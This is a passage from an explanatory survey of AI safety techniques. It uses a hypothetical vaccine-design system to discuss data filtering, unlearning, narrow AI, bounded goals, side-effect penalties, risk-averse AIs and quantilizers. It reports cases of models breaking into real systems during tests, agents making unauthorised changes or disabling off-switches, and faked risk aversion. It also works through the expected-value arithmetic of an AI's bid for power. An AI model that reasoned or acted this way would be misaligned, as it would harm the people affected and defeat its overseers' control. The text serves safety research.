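The strongest version skipped the third step and dropped every document the search had flagged. This removed about 8 per cent of the main training set and 9 per cent of the set used for a shorter final stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training did.

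O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of these questions right, so the researchers removed those that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that did not show the model a list of options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

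The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. However, the test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the questions about threats. A vaccine system would need both subjects, so the results are only weak evidence that it could still do its job after filtering.

The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the filtered-out material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo one of the best of those safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the threat questions. O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not much training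 in absolute terms. They think the expense of assembling expert text may hinder misuse more than the expense of computing.

Filtering did not stop a model from using facts that someone gave it. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding a different safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both supplied the passage and trained the models further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise warns that a model without dangerous knowledge may still get it from search tools. The vaccine system would have this kind of access every day, because its job includes reading papers.

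Filtering also seems to be poor at preventing harmful tendencies. Other researchers had found that models trained with less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a few documents, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering can stop a model from learning a dangerous recipe but not from becoming willing to deceive.

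### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents is wasteful, because a long article about farming may contain only one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In the stricter version, they replaced every token classified as medical with a blank marker.

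The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After the stricter filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about a 30th of the computing. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on medical examinations, slightly lower than unfiltered models on biology and about the same on other subjects.

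Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge made it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions, even though the model knew less about medicine. After training on examples of refusals, the model with the strictest filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. It probably only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which were unfamiliar. If a filter had removed knowledge of both vaccines and weapons, a health agency could therefore have trouble getting the model to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about weapons.

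Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the developers of the *Deep Ignorance* classifier set it to catch 98 per cent of text on the unwanted subject, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was on that subject. Missed text may matter more than wrongly flagged text, because large models can learn from very little. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in documents otherwise in English.

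Even if a filter removes every document that states a dangerous fact, a capable model might still work out the fact from the harmless documents that remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question, along with whether filtering can separate closely related abilities, such as attacking and defending computer networks.

### Removing knowledge afterwards or confining it

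Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. In one leading method, RMU, they train the model until its internal activity on the unwanted subject resembles random noise, while trying to leave its activity on other subjects unchanged. The model then seems ignorant of the subject, but a little further training brings the knowledge back, which suggests that much of it remained in the model.

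Shilov and colleagues tried a method between filtering and unlearning. They let the model learn the unwanted subject but confined it to a small part of the network, which they later deleted:

1. In each layer, they reserved a few components for the unwanted subject. In the largest model, these were one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
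2. When the model trained on text about that subject, only the reserved components could change.
3. When it trained on text that was clearly about something else, they switched the reserved components off, so that the model learned to work without them.
4. When they were unsure what a text was about, they let the whole network change.
5. After training, they set the reserved components to zero.

They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model they trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much more biology text each model had to be trained on to predict biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge.

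| Method | Further biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology and deleting it | 92 million tokens |

Rathi and Radford found a similar gap in their 1.8-billion-parameter models, where strict token filtering withstood 13 times as much further training as RMU. With every method they tested, larger models withstood less further training relative to their original training, and this decline was steepest for RMU.

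Confinement works better than filtering when some of the text is unlabelled. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved components, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. Once the reserved components had begun to specialise in Spanish, training on unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly those components.

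Confinement made training about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient in the Wikipedia experiment, but one training run gives developers two models, and they could give the complete one to people they trust. The models in the experiment were very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text. The researchers expect that, as with filtering, a model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied.

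*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) used an earlier version of the method to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and marked 20 words for confinement. This is a difficulty for a health agency because the list included "antibodies", "influenza" and "vaccine".

These experiments all measured knowledge that people might misuse, and none tested whether a model without that knowledge makes safer plans of its own.

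### Building a specialist

A specialist system might also be less likely to cause harm by pursuing its own plans, because acting alone in the world requires a wide range of skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) make this point in *On the creation of narrow AI*, but they found two obstacles to building such a system. A network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill, and once it has learned many skills, the unwanted ones may be hard to remove.

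To study learning, the researchers invented a type of task in which a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must classify the number of 1s in certain positions as odd or even. Four simple tasks each used four positions, and a harder task used all 16 of those positions. The researchers trained 40 networks on all five tasks and another 40 on the harder task alone, with up to 2 billion examples for each network.

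| Training | Networks that learned the harder task |
|---|---|
| All five tasks | 27 of 40 |
| Harder task alone | 0 of 40 |

A network that has learned the simple tasks can solve the harder one by combining four answers, while a network that hasn't learned them has to find a pattern across 16 positions at once. Something similar could happen with vaccines if predicting an immune response depended on skills a model learned from chemistry or even ordinary language. But Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need to be trained on a vast collection of text.

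The other approach, called pruning, is to train a general network and then remove the parts that a narrow task does not need. The researchers trained a network on two families of these puzzles and tried to keep only one. When they removed as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, some of the unwanted skill often survived because both skills used the same parts of the network. They got better results by first training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero. In the network they examined most closely, the unwanted skill then did not come back.

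They also pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning the model and then training it a little more worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to copy a larger model. But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method had apparently not found a separate set of Python components. Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities, so their results leave open whether the models are narrow.

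They think the prospects for narrow models depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model has learned many separate skills, developers should be able to copy the ones they need into a smaller network. If its ability comes from a single general method of reasoning, an equally strong specialist may be impossible, or may have to contain that method.

### Narrow training with broad effects

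As a shortcut, many developers train a general model a little further on one subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that such training can change a model's behaviour well outside that subject. When training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with more misalignment on some test questions than on others. They could partly predict this pattern from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training. The training also changed the model's internal activity in similar ways on the narrow task and on the unrelated questions. They tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow task equally well while clearly leaving the model better behaved elsewhere.

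These findings suggest that giving a system a narrow task does not make it safe by itself. Suppose the health agency trains a general chatbot on laboratory reports, some of which conceal failed experiments. The chatbot might give less honest answers on other subjects too, and although its job would be narrow, it would still have all the knowledge it had before.

The findings on emergent misalignment are much less relevant to a system that was narrow from the start. A network that has learned only the shapes of proteins cannot hold a conversation, so it has fewer behaviours that bad training could corrupt. The experiments used models that already had broad abilities, so they do not show whether a narrow system would have the same problem.

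### Whether important work can stay narrow

In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that tasks which sound narrow often need general intelligence. Years ago, senior people in AI suggested to them that a very persuasive system could convince the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The system would only talk, with no access to robots or laboratories.

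Yudkowsky and Soares reply that talking is not a narrow task. The system has to predict how a politician who knows its reputation and is on guard would react to many possible remarks, and find the few that would convince her. They argue that a system able to do this must be able to think at least the thoughts people can, and could use the same ability on any other problem. They compare the plan to training a system to drive red cars and relying on it being unable to drive blue ones.

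Some tasks really are narrow, such as writing mathematical proofs for a program to check. They object that these tasks would not achieve enough, and say nobody has told them which theorem would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. They also do not think it is a coincidence that Deep Blue, which beat the world's best human chess player in the 1990s, did not transform the economy, while ChatGPT made people expect a transformation.

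*Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay by Mateusz published by the research group Convergence Analysis, is more hopeful. It describes a space with one dimension for each ability a system could have. Some combinations of abilities would let a system do enormous damage that nobody could interrupt, while others would deliver most of the benefits people want from very advanced AI. Mateusz conjectures that a "Goldilocks Zone" lies between the two, where a system is useful enough to be worth building but lacks the abilities that would make it catastrophic. Developers who were unsure whether a system was inside the zone would also need to be able to notice harmful effects early and stop them.

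Mateusz cites AlphaFold, which helps biological research and is not going to cause a catastrophe on its own. He also notes that the language models of early 2025 had very uneven abilities. One model could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly. That evidence was weak, since nobody had designed the gaps and Mateusz did not know how long they would last. He leaves open whether the zone exists, how large it is and whether a system that starts inside it would stay there.

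One of its examples, similar to the vaccine system, is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or small lumps of lab-grown tissue. The assistant must understand scientific papers, use search tools and design experiments, but it must not be good at human psychology or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere. An independent person or program would check every experiment for safety before the assistant ran it.

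Whether the vaccine system could fit this description depends on which parts of the project it does:

| Part of the project | What the system has to know | Can it stay narrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing molecules | Protein chemistry and immunology | Probably, as AlphaFold suggests |
| Reading papers and planning experiments | Language and a wide range of biology | Partly, since papers can supply facts that designers left out |
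| Dealing with volunteers, suppliers and regulators | How people and institutions behave | Probably not |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about persuasion applies fully only to the last row. It barely applies to a system that proposes molecules, because that work doesn't require a model of a politician. Their other objection does not apply to vaccines, since a vaccine can be worth having even if it does nothing to stop someone from building a dangerous AI. A successful AI that specialises in vaccines would show that a narrow system can be useful, but not that narrow systems can deliver most of what people hope to get from advanced AI.

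The agency could keep the system narrow by having its staff do the work in the last row, but this would take more time and create pressure to hand that work to the system later. It would limit the system's ability to carry out dangerous plans of its own, but would do less to prevent misuse. A system that understands how antibodies block a virus probably also knows things that would help someone trying to get around them. Mateusz lists medical research among the high-risk domains, where the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause great harm. Filtering out the virology would make the system useless for vaccines, so the agency would have to control who could use it.

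## Goals that can be fully satisfied

Domain restriction alone can't make a vaccine system safe, because the system needs too much dangerous knowledge. But it might still have no use for power if its goal took very little to achieve. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, was unambitious because nothing outside the room could raise its reward. Other designs let a system act in the world but give it a goal it can finish, or one for which extra resources soon stop mattering.

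Most of these designs use a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

| Design | What the vaccine system does |
|---|---|
| Small task | Makes it as likely as possible that one working vaccine exists |
| Bounded utility function | Maximises a score that rises with the number of doses but has an upper limit |
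| Satisficer | Accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95 per cent chance of producing a vaccine |
| Side-effect penalty | Loses points for changing things that the task does not require it to change |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a likely, modest gain in resources to a gamble on an enormous one |

### Why a small task is not enough

Suppose the system's utility is 1 if at least one working vaccine exists and 0 if none does. If P is the probability that one exists, its expected utility is

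1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P.

The task is finite, but the system still gains from anything that raises P. After successful trials, P might be 0.999. If the system could take over a second laboratory and repeat every test, P might rise to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but if taking over the laboratory has no downside for the system, it is the better plan. The system could then look for a way to reach 0.99999. This is the same endless checking as in Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips.

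An upper limit on utility does not help, because the agent can still increase its expected utility by making a valuable outcome more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly expect an advanced AI to keep using more matter and energy, if only to "get what it wants a little more reliably".

In an essay on the book, Carlsmith gives the same reply that he gives to the classic argument, which is that a system may have some reason to seek power but not enough reason to do it. The vaccine example shows how much the consequences of failure can matter. If a failed bid for power would lead the agency to shut down the project and destroy the vaccine, a bid with probability p of success is worth p × 0.9999, while honest work is worth 0.999. The system would need to be more than 99.91 per cent sure of success. If its goal were instead to make as many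 doses as possible, and power would let it make a thousand times as many, it would accept a chance of success of about one in a thousand.

So a small task gives protection against a system whose bid for power might fail, but little against one that is almost certain to succeed. The protection also depends on a failed bid putting the system's goal at risk. Once the vaccine is safely in use, a failed bid might leave P at 0.999, and then even a small chance of success would make the bid worthwhile to the system.

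Carlsmith would prefer an AI that judges each action by whether it follows the instructions, not by how much it raises the chance that they are carried out. Such an AI could stop checking because nobody had told it to continue. He accepts that this gets harder when the instructions call for a difficult long-term result, since the AI may find a harmful method that its rules don't cover.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

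A satisficer does not have to keep checking. If it needs a 95 per cent chance of a vaccine and has a plan with a 96 per cent chance, it can carry out that plan and ignore ways to improve it. But the threshold does not tell it which acceptable plan to choose. Seizing every laboratory in the country might offer a 99.9 per cent chance, which also passes. A satisficer needs some further rule for choosing, and its safety depends on that rule. (A quantilizer, for example, picks at random from the better actions of a base policy.)

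Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, pointed out that one acceptable plan is to build a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists].

The exception is when others would punish the agent for being a maximiser. If planning well is hard and rewriting its own code is easy, the satisficer's easiest option may be to turn itself into a maximiser and do the planning that way. One commenter warned in 2009 that a satisficer might also build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it, and that this maximiser could keep running after the satisficer had met its goal.

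Another commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin and gets 8 paperclips if she loses. If she wins, she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected total to 9.

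Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy in advance and keeping to it. Armstrong took this as a sign that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway. But other readers pointed out that a satisficer that already has an acceptable honest plan has no particular reason to change. Armstrong's argument therefore shows only that nothing stops a satisficer from becoming a maximiser, which is weaker than the claim in his essay's title but still a serious problem for a safety measure.

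Some of the disagreement came from two different definitions. Armstrong's satisficer compares its *expected* result with the threshold. If it needs an expected million doses, it would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of making 10¹⁵ doses, because that gamble yields a million doses on average. An agent that caps each result at a million before averaging would value the same gamble at a thousandth of a dose and reject it. But this second agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it has a reason to check its results endlessly.

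Armstrong also tried to design an agent that would remain satisfied. If the agent must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reaches that level, because it then can't receive evidence that would lower its expected utility.

### Aiming for a range

A target with an upper limit gives an agent a reason not to overshoot. A commenter on Armstrong's essay suggested giving an agent a utility of 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would avoid becoming an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would make far too many paperclips and so get a utility of 0.

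Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed this idea into "aspiration-based designs". Before acting, the agent works out, for each possible action, the lowest and highest expected results it could still reach afterwards. It considers only actions that keep its target range within reach, and among these it can prefer those that seem safer by other criteria.

Suppose the health agency asks for between 9 and 11 million doses. The vaccine system would reject a plan to build a helper that made as many doses as possible, because the expected result might be 500 million and nothing the system did later could bring the total back into range. But it could build a helper that maximised the chance of landing between 9 and 11 million, and that helper would have the same reason as before to keep checking. Armstrong made much the same objection to the commenter, whose agent he considered just another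 maximiser with a bounded utility function. A target range rules out the simplest kind of dangerous helper, but whether the agent acts safely still depends on how it chooses among the remaining plans.

### Penalising side effects

An agent can also do harm while working towards a small result that is exactly what was asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly.

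Less dramatic side effects are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. Among runs that achieved the requested goal, 12.8 per cent included unauthorised changes, which a test that checked only for success would have missed.

Designers cannot list every harmful side effect in advance, so some researchers penalise large effects in general. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, which measures an action's effect by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The method penalises both breaking a machine, which makes many goals harder to reach, and acquiring a laboratory, which makes many goals easier to reach.

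The designers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × [the sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)],

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

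Suppose the vaccine system has two auxiliary goals, running a cancer trial and making antibiotics. If it does nothing, it could collect 10 points for either. It can test its vaccine in its own laboratory, which uses up some supplies, or it can take over a second laboratory and get a better result. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the figures are:

| Action | Ordinary reward | Points available for each auxiliary goal | Change, as a share of 20 | Reward after the penalty |
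|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use its own laboratory | 0.8 | 9 and 10 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Take over a second laboratory | 1.0 | 16 and 18 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.53 |

The system uses its own laboratory, although nobody told it that taking over another one was wrong. It would take over the second laboratory if λ were below about 0.31, and it would do nothing if λ were above 16.

### Choosing what to compare with

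The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Designers could choose a different baseline, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already identified that choice as a difficulty. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent receives a penalty for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to prevent them. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. A robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt might put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot.

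Turner and colleagues tested these choices on small grids, each of which offered an agent one tempting side effect:

| Agent | Side effects it caused |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushed a crate into a corner for good, bumped into a person, disabled its off-switch |
| Compared with the starting state | Disabled its off-switch, blocked a pallet that was already moving |
| Compared with never having acted | Put the rescued vase back on the belt |
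| Penalised only for losing abilities | Disabled its off-switch |
| Full method | None |

The off-switch shows why the method penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. In one test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that an agent's abilities to reach quite different goals tend to rise and fall together.

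However, the full method had a perfect model of each grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch. Its penalty was too small because it compared only the next step, and an agent that did nothing for one step still had time to disable the switch.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a much harder set of game levels in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells. The researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. They used one auxiliary goal, which a program generated from what the agent saw while moving at random.

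| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary RL | Reward, compared with ordinary RL |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These were good results for 2020, since the penalty often did not reduce the agent's performance. However, it did not prevent damage during training, and when the researchers made the penalty severe enough, the agent stopped moving.

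### A vaccine that works changes a lot

If a vaccine ends an epidemic, laboratories and suppliers reopen, and the system can do many things it couldn't do before. The formula may penalise this large effect heavily, even though the agency wants it. The system might then score better by finishing the vaccine and never releasing it.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a severe penalty and reducing λ until the agent does something useful. This works well in the laboratory example, where the system starts using its own laboratory when λ falls to 16, long before λ is low enough for it to take over another. But the first plan the agent adopts is always the one with the most reward per unit of penalty. If releasing a vaccine changes more than taking over a laboratory does, the agent could adopt the dangerous plan first. Designers could exempt the effects they want, but they would then have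 to specify in advance which consequences of ending an epidemic are part of the task.

The original method has also been hard to use outside games. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that such measures require observing the state of the environment, which an agent in the real world can rarely do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers and adjusts the severity of the penalty whenever harm occurs.

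*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another. Some favours were traps that could harm a team that was not present. A penalty for harmful favours reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced how often agents did favours at all, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. With an automatic check that showed the agents exactly which piece of code had caused an error, harm fell to 20.7 per cent and the agents did more favours than before. At least some of the harm seems to have come from agents not knowing what their actions would break, and better information can fix that without making them less willing to do favours. Better information would not restrain an agent that understood the harm and had something to gain from it.

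### Preferring a modest payment to a gamble on power

People could also pay an agent to behave well if it did not value enormous wealth much more than a modest sum. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra dollar or hour of computing is worth less to them than the one before. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, it might still prefer cooperating for a small payment, which it could spend on those goals, to making a risky bid for power.

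They recommend a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, an agent with $394 already has 98 per cent of all the utility that wealth could ever give it.

Suppose the vaccine system estimates that a bid for power has a 50 per cent chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. The agency offers $394 for honest work, but the system estimates only a 51 per cent chance that the agency will pay.

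| Option | Expected money, if success brings $1 trillion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for power | $500 billion | 0.5000 |
| Work for the payment | $201 | 0.5001 |

An agent that cared only about expected money would try to seize power, but the risk-averse system works for the payment. It would do so even if seizing power successfully brought control of the universe, because its utility can never exceed 1. If the system discounts future income by 10 per cent a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. At α = 0.000001, the agency would have to offer a present value of about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be a good price for the work of a very capable system.

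Designers can also make an agent too risk-averse. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. At α = 0.01, the theft has an expected utility of only 0.09, so the agent works for the payment. At α = 0.1, the theft has an expected utility of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for the payment, so the agent steals.

A deal is possible only if the agent thinks it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in taking power. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be too confident of taking power to accept a deal. They hope to make deals with less powerful systems, which could, in return for payment, reveal their bad goals or help make later systems safe. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse AIs would not make the early, failed attempts to take power that might warn people of the danger, and would try only when nobody could stop them. The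 reply was that an AI that revealed its bad goals for money would provide the same warning without the damage. This depends on the AI trusting the offer, so developers would have to keep their promises to AIs and show that they had done so.

Aversion to bad outcomes can itself make an agent dangerous. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare. It might refuse to release a treatment that would almost certainly do great good if the treatment slightly raised the risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against giving an AI with this kind of risk aversion the goal of maximising welfare, and think the aversion fits better with following instructions within limits.

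### Training models to be risk-averse

Developers can easily check whether a model chose the right gamble, because they can calculate the answer from the formula. But they can safely offer only small gambles in training, while the choice that matters is whether to attempt something like a takeover. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model learns from small gambles generalizes to much larger ones in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes choices and then offered it imaginary prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

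| Training | How often it chose the safe option at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting its internal activity while it answers | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |

The change is large, but a model that gambles in 30 per cent of such cases is not a reliable safeguard, as the researchers acknowledge.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote short descriptions with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if they had always been given the description. The training contained no menus of numbered gambles. When the researchers changed the format of the test questions, for example by putting the choice inside a longer task, the best of these Qwen models chose correctly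 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained directly on gambles did so 46 to 57 per cent of the time. In the Gemma family, the models trained on gambles did as well or better. The largest Gemma model became too cautious and turned down every favourable bet in one test.

All four models also became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, although nobody had trained them to do this. A shorter planning horizon might make a system safer, but it could also weaken the deal, because a system that gives little weight to next year's wages has less reason to protect them.

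Both experiments tested models on imaginary gambles, usually with stated probabilities. A system with a real chance to take power would have to estimate the odds itself. It might also have learned to fake risk aversion in training while waiting for a better opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill think risk-aversion training would make such faking less likely, partly because many goals are compatible with risk aversion, so training does not have to produce exactly the right one. They still expect trouble if a system wants vast resources and knows it is in training before it becomes risk-averse.

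## Optimising less strongly: quantilizers, KL penalties and a middle level of capability

Small tasks and risk aversion change a system's goal. Designers can also keep an imperfect goal and limit how hard the system optimises for it. If a vaccine system accepts a fairly good plan of a kind researchers sometimes choose themselves, it is less likely to pick the rare plan that scores well for a bad reason.

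### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It makes a choice in four steps:

1. It starts from a base policy, which gives every possible plan a probability. This could be the probability that a human researcher would choose the plan.
2. It ranks the plans by expected score.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked plans, going down the list until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q.
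4. It picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose the vaccine system has to choose a trial plan, and its score rewards fast answers. With q = 10%, it keeps the top two plans and a fifth of the probability of the third:

| Trial plan | Score | Researchers' probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the outbreak grow around the trial sites | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
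| Unusually efficient trial | 8 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Improved trial | 6 | 25% | 50% |
| Routine trial | 4 | 70% | 0% |

The average score rises from 4.7 to 7.0. The quantilizer lets the outbreak grow one time in a hundred, which is ten times as often as the researchers would but far less often than a maximiser, which would do so every time.

Ten is also the most by which this quantilizer can multiply the probability of any plan. Let D(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability, and h(a) the harm that the score leaves out. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

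sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × h(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. Designers only need good reason to think the base policy does little harm on average, and don't have to know which plans are harmful.

If one human action in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%, the bound is 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten thousand. That may be acceptable for a single choice, but the risk adds up:

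| Number of choices | Risk under the base policy | Highest risk under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |

These figures assume that the one-in-a-million rate holds in every situation the quantilizer reaches, which may not be true. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and a researcher would take each of them one time in a hundred. She would take all three one time in a million, but a quantilizer that chose each step from the top 1% could take all three every time. If it ranked complete three-step plans instead, the chance would again be at most one in ten thousand, but for a long project it would have to rank plans for the whole project in advance. According to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), she showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

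Quantilizers have an advantage over satisficers, which may accept a plan to build a maximiser. A quantilizer will seldom build one if people would hardly ever do so, however well the plan scores.

### When quantilizing is the best choice

Taylor also proved that, under certain assumptions, no other method gives a better guarantee. Suppose designers know only that the base policy's average hidden harm is at most k. Any method that makes some plan 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy could be 100 times as harmful, because all the hidden harm might lie in that plan. Given a limit on how many times likelier any plan can become, a method scores highest by raising the best-scoring plans to that limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent has no such limit if it always takes the single action with the best mix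 of score and familiarity.

The guaranteed result is the average score minus k/q. If k is 0.2 points in the trial example, the figures are:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Highest hidden harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (pure imitation) | 4.7 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 8.2 | 20.0 | −11.8 |

A moderate amount of optimisation gives the best guarantee here. With a larger k, pure imitation would win.

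All of this assumes that the score can leave out harms but not benefits. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. For example, routine trials might train local nurses, a benefit the score ignores. The researchers' hidden harms would then look small on average partly because this benefit offsets them, but a 10% quantilizer never runs routine trials, so it would lose that offset.

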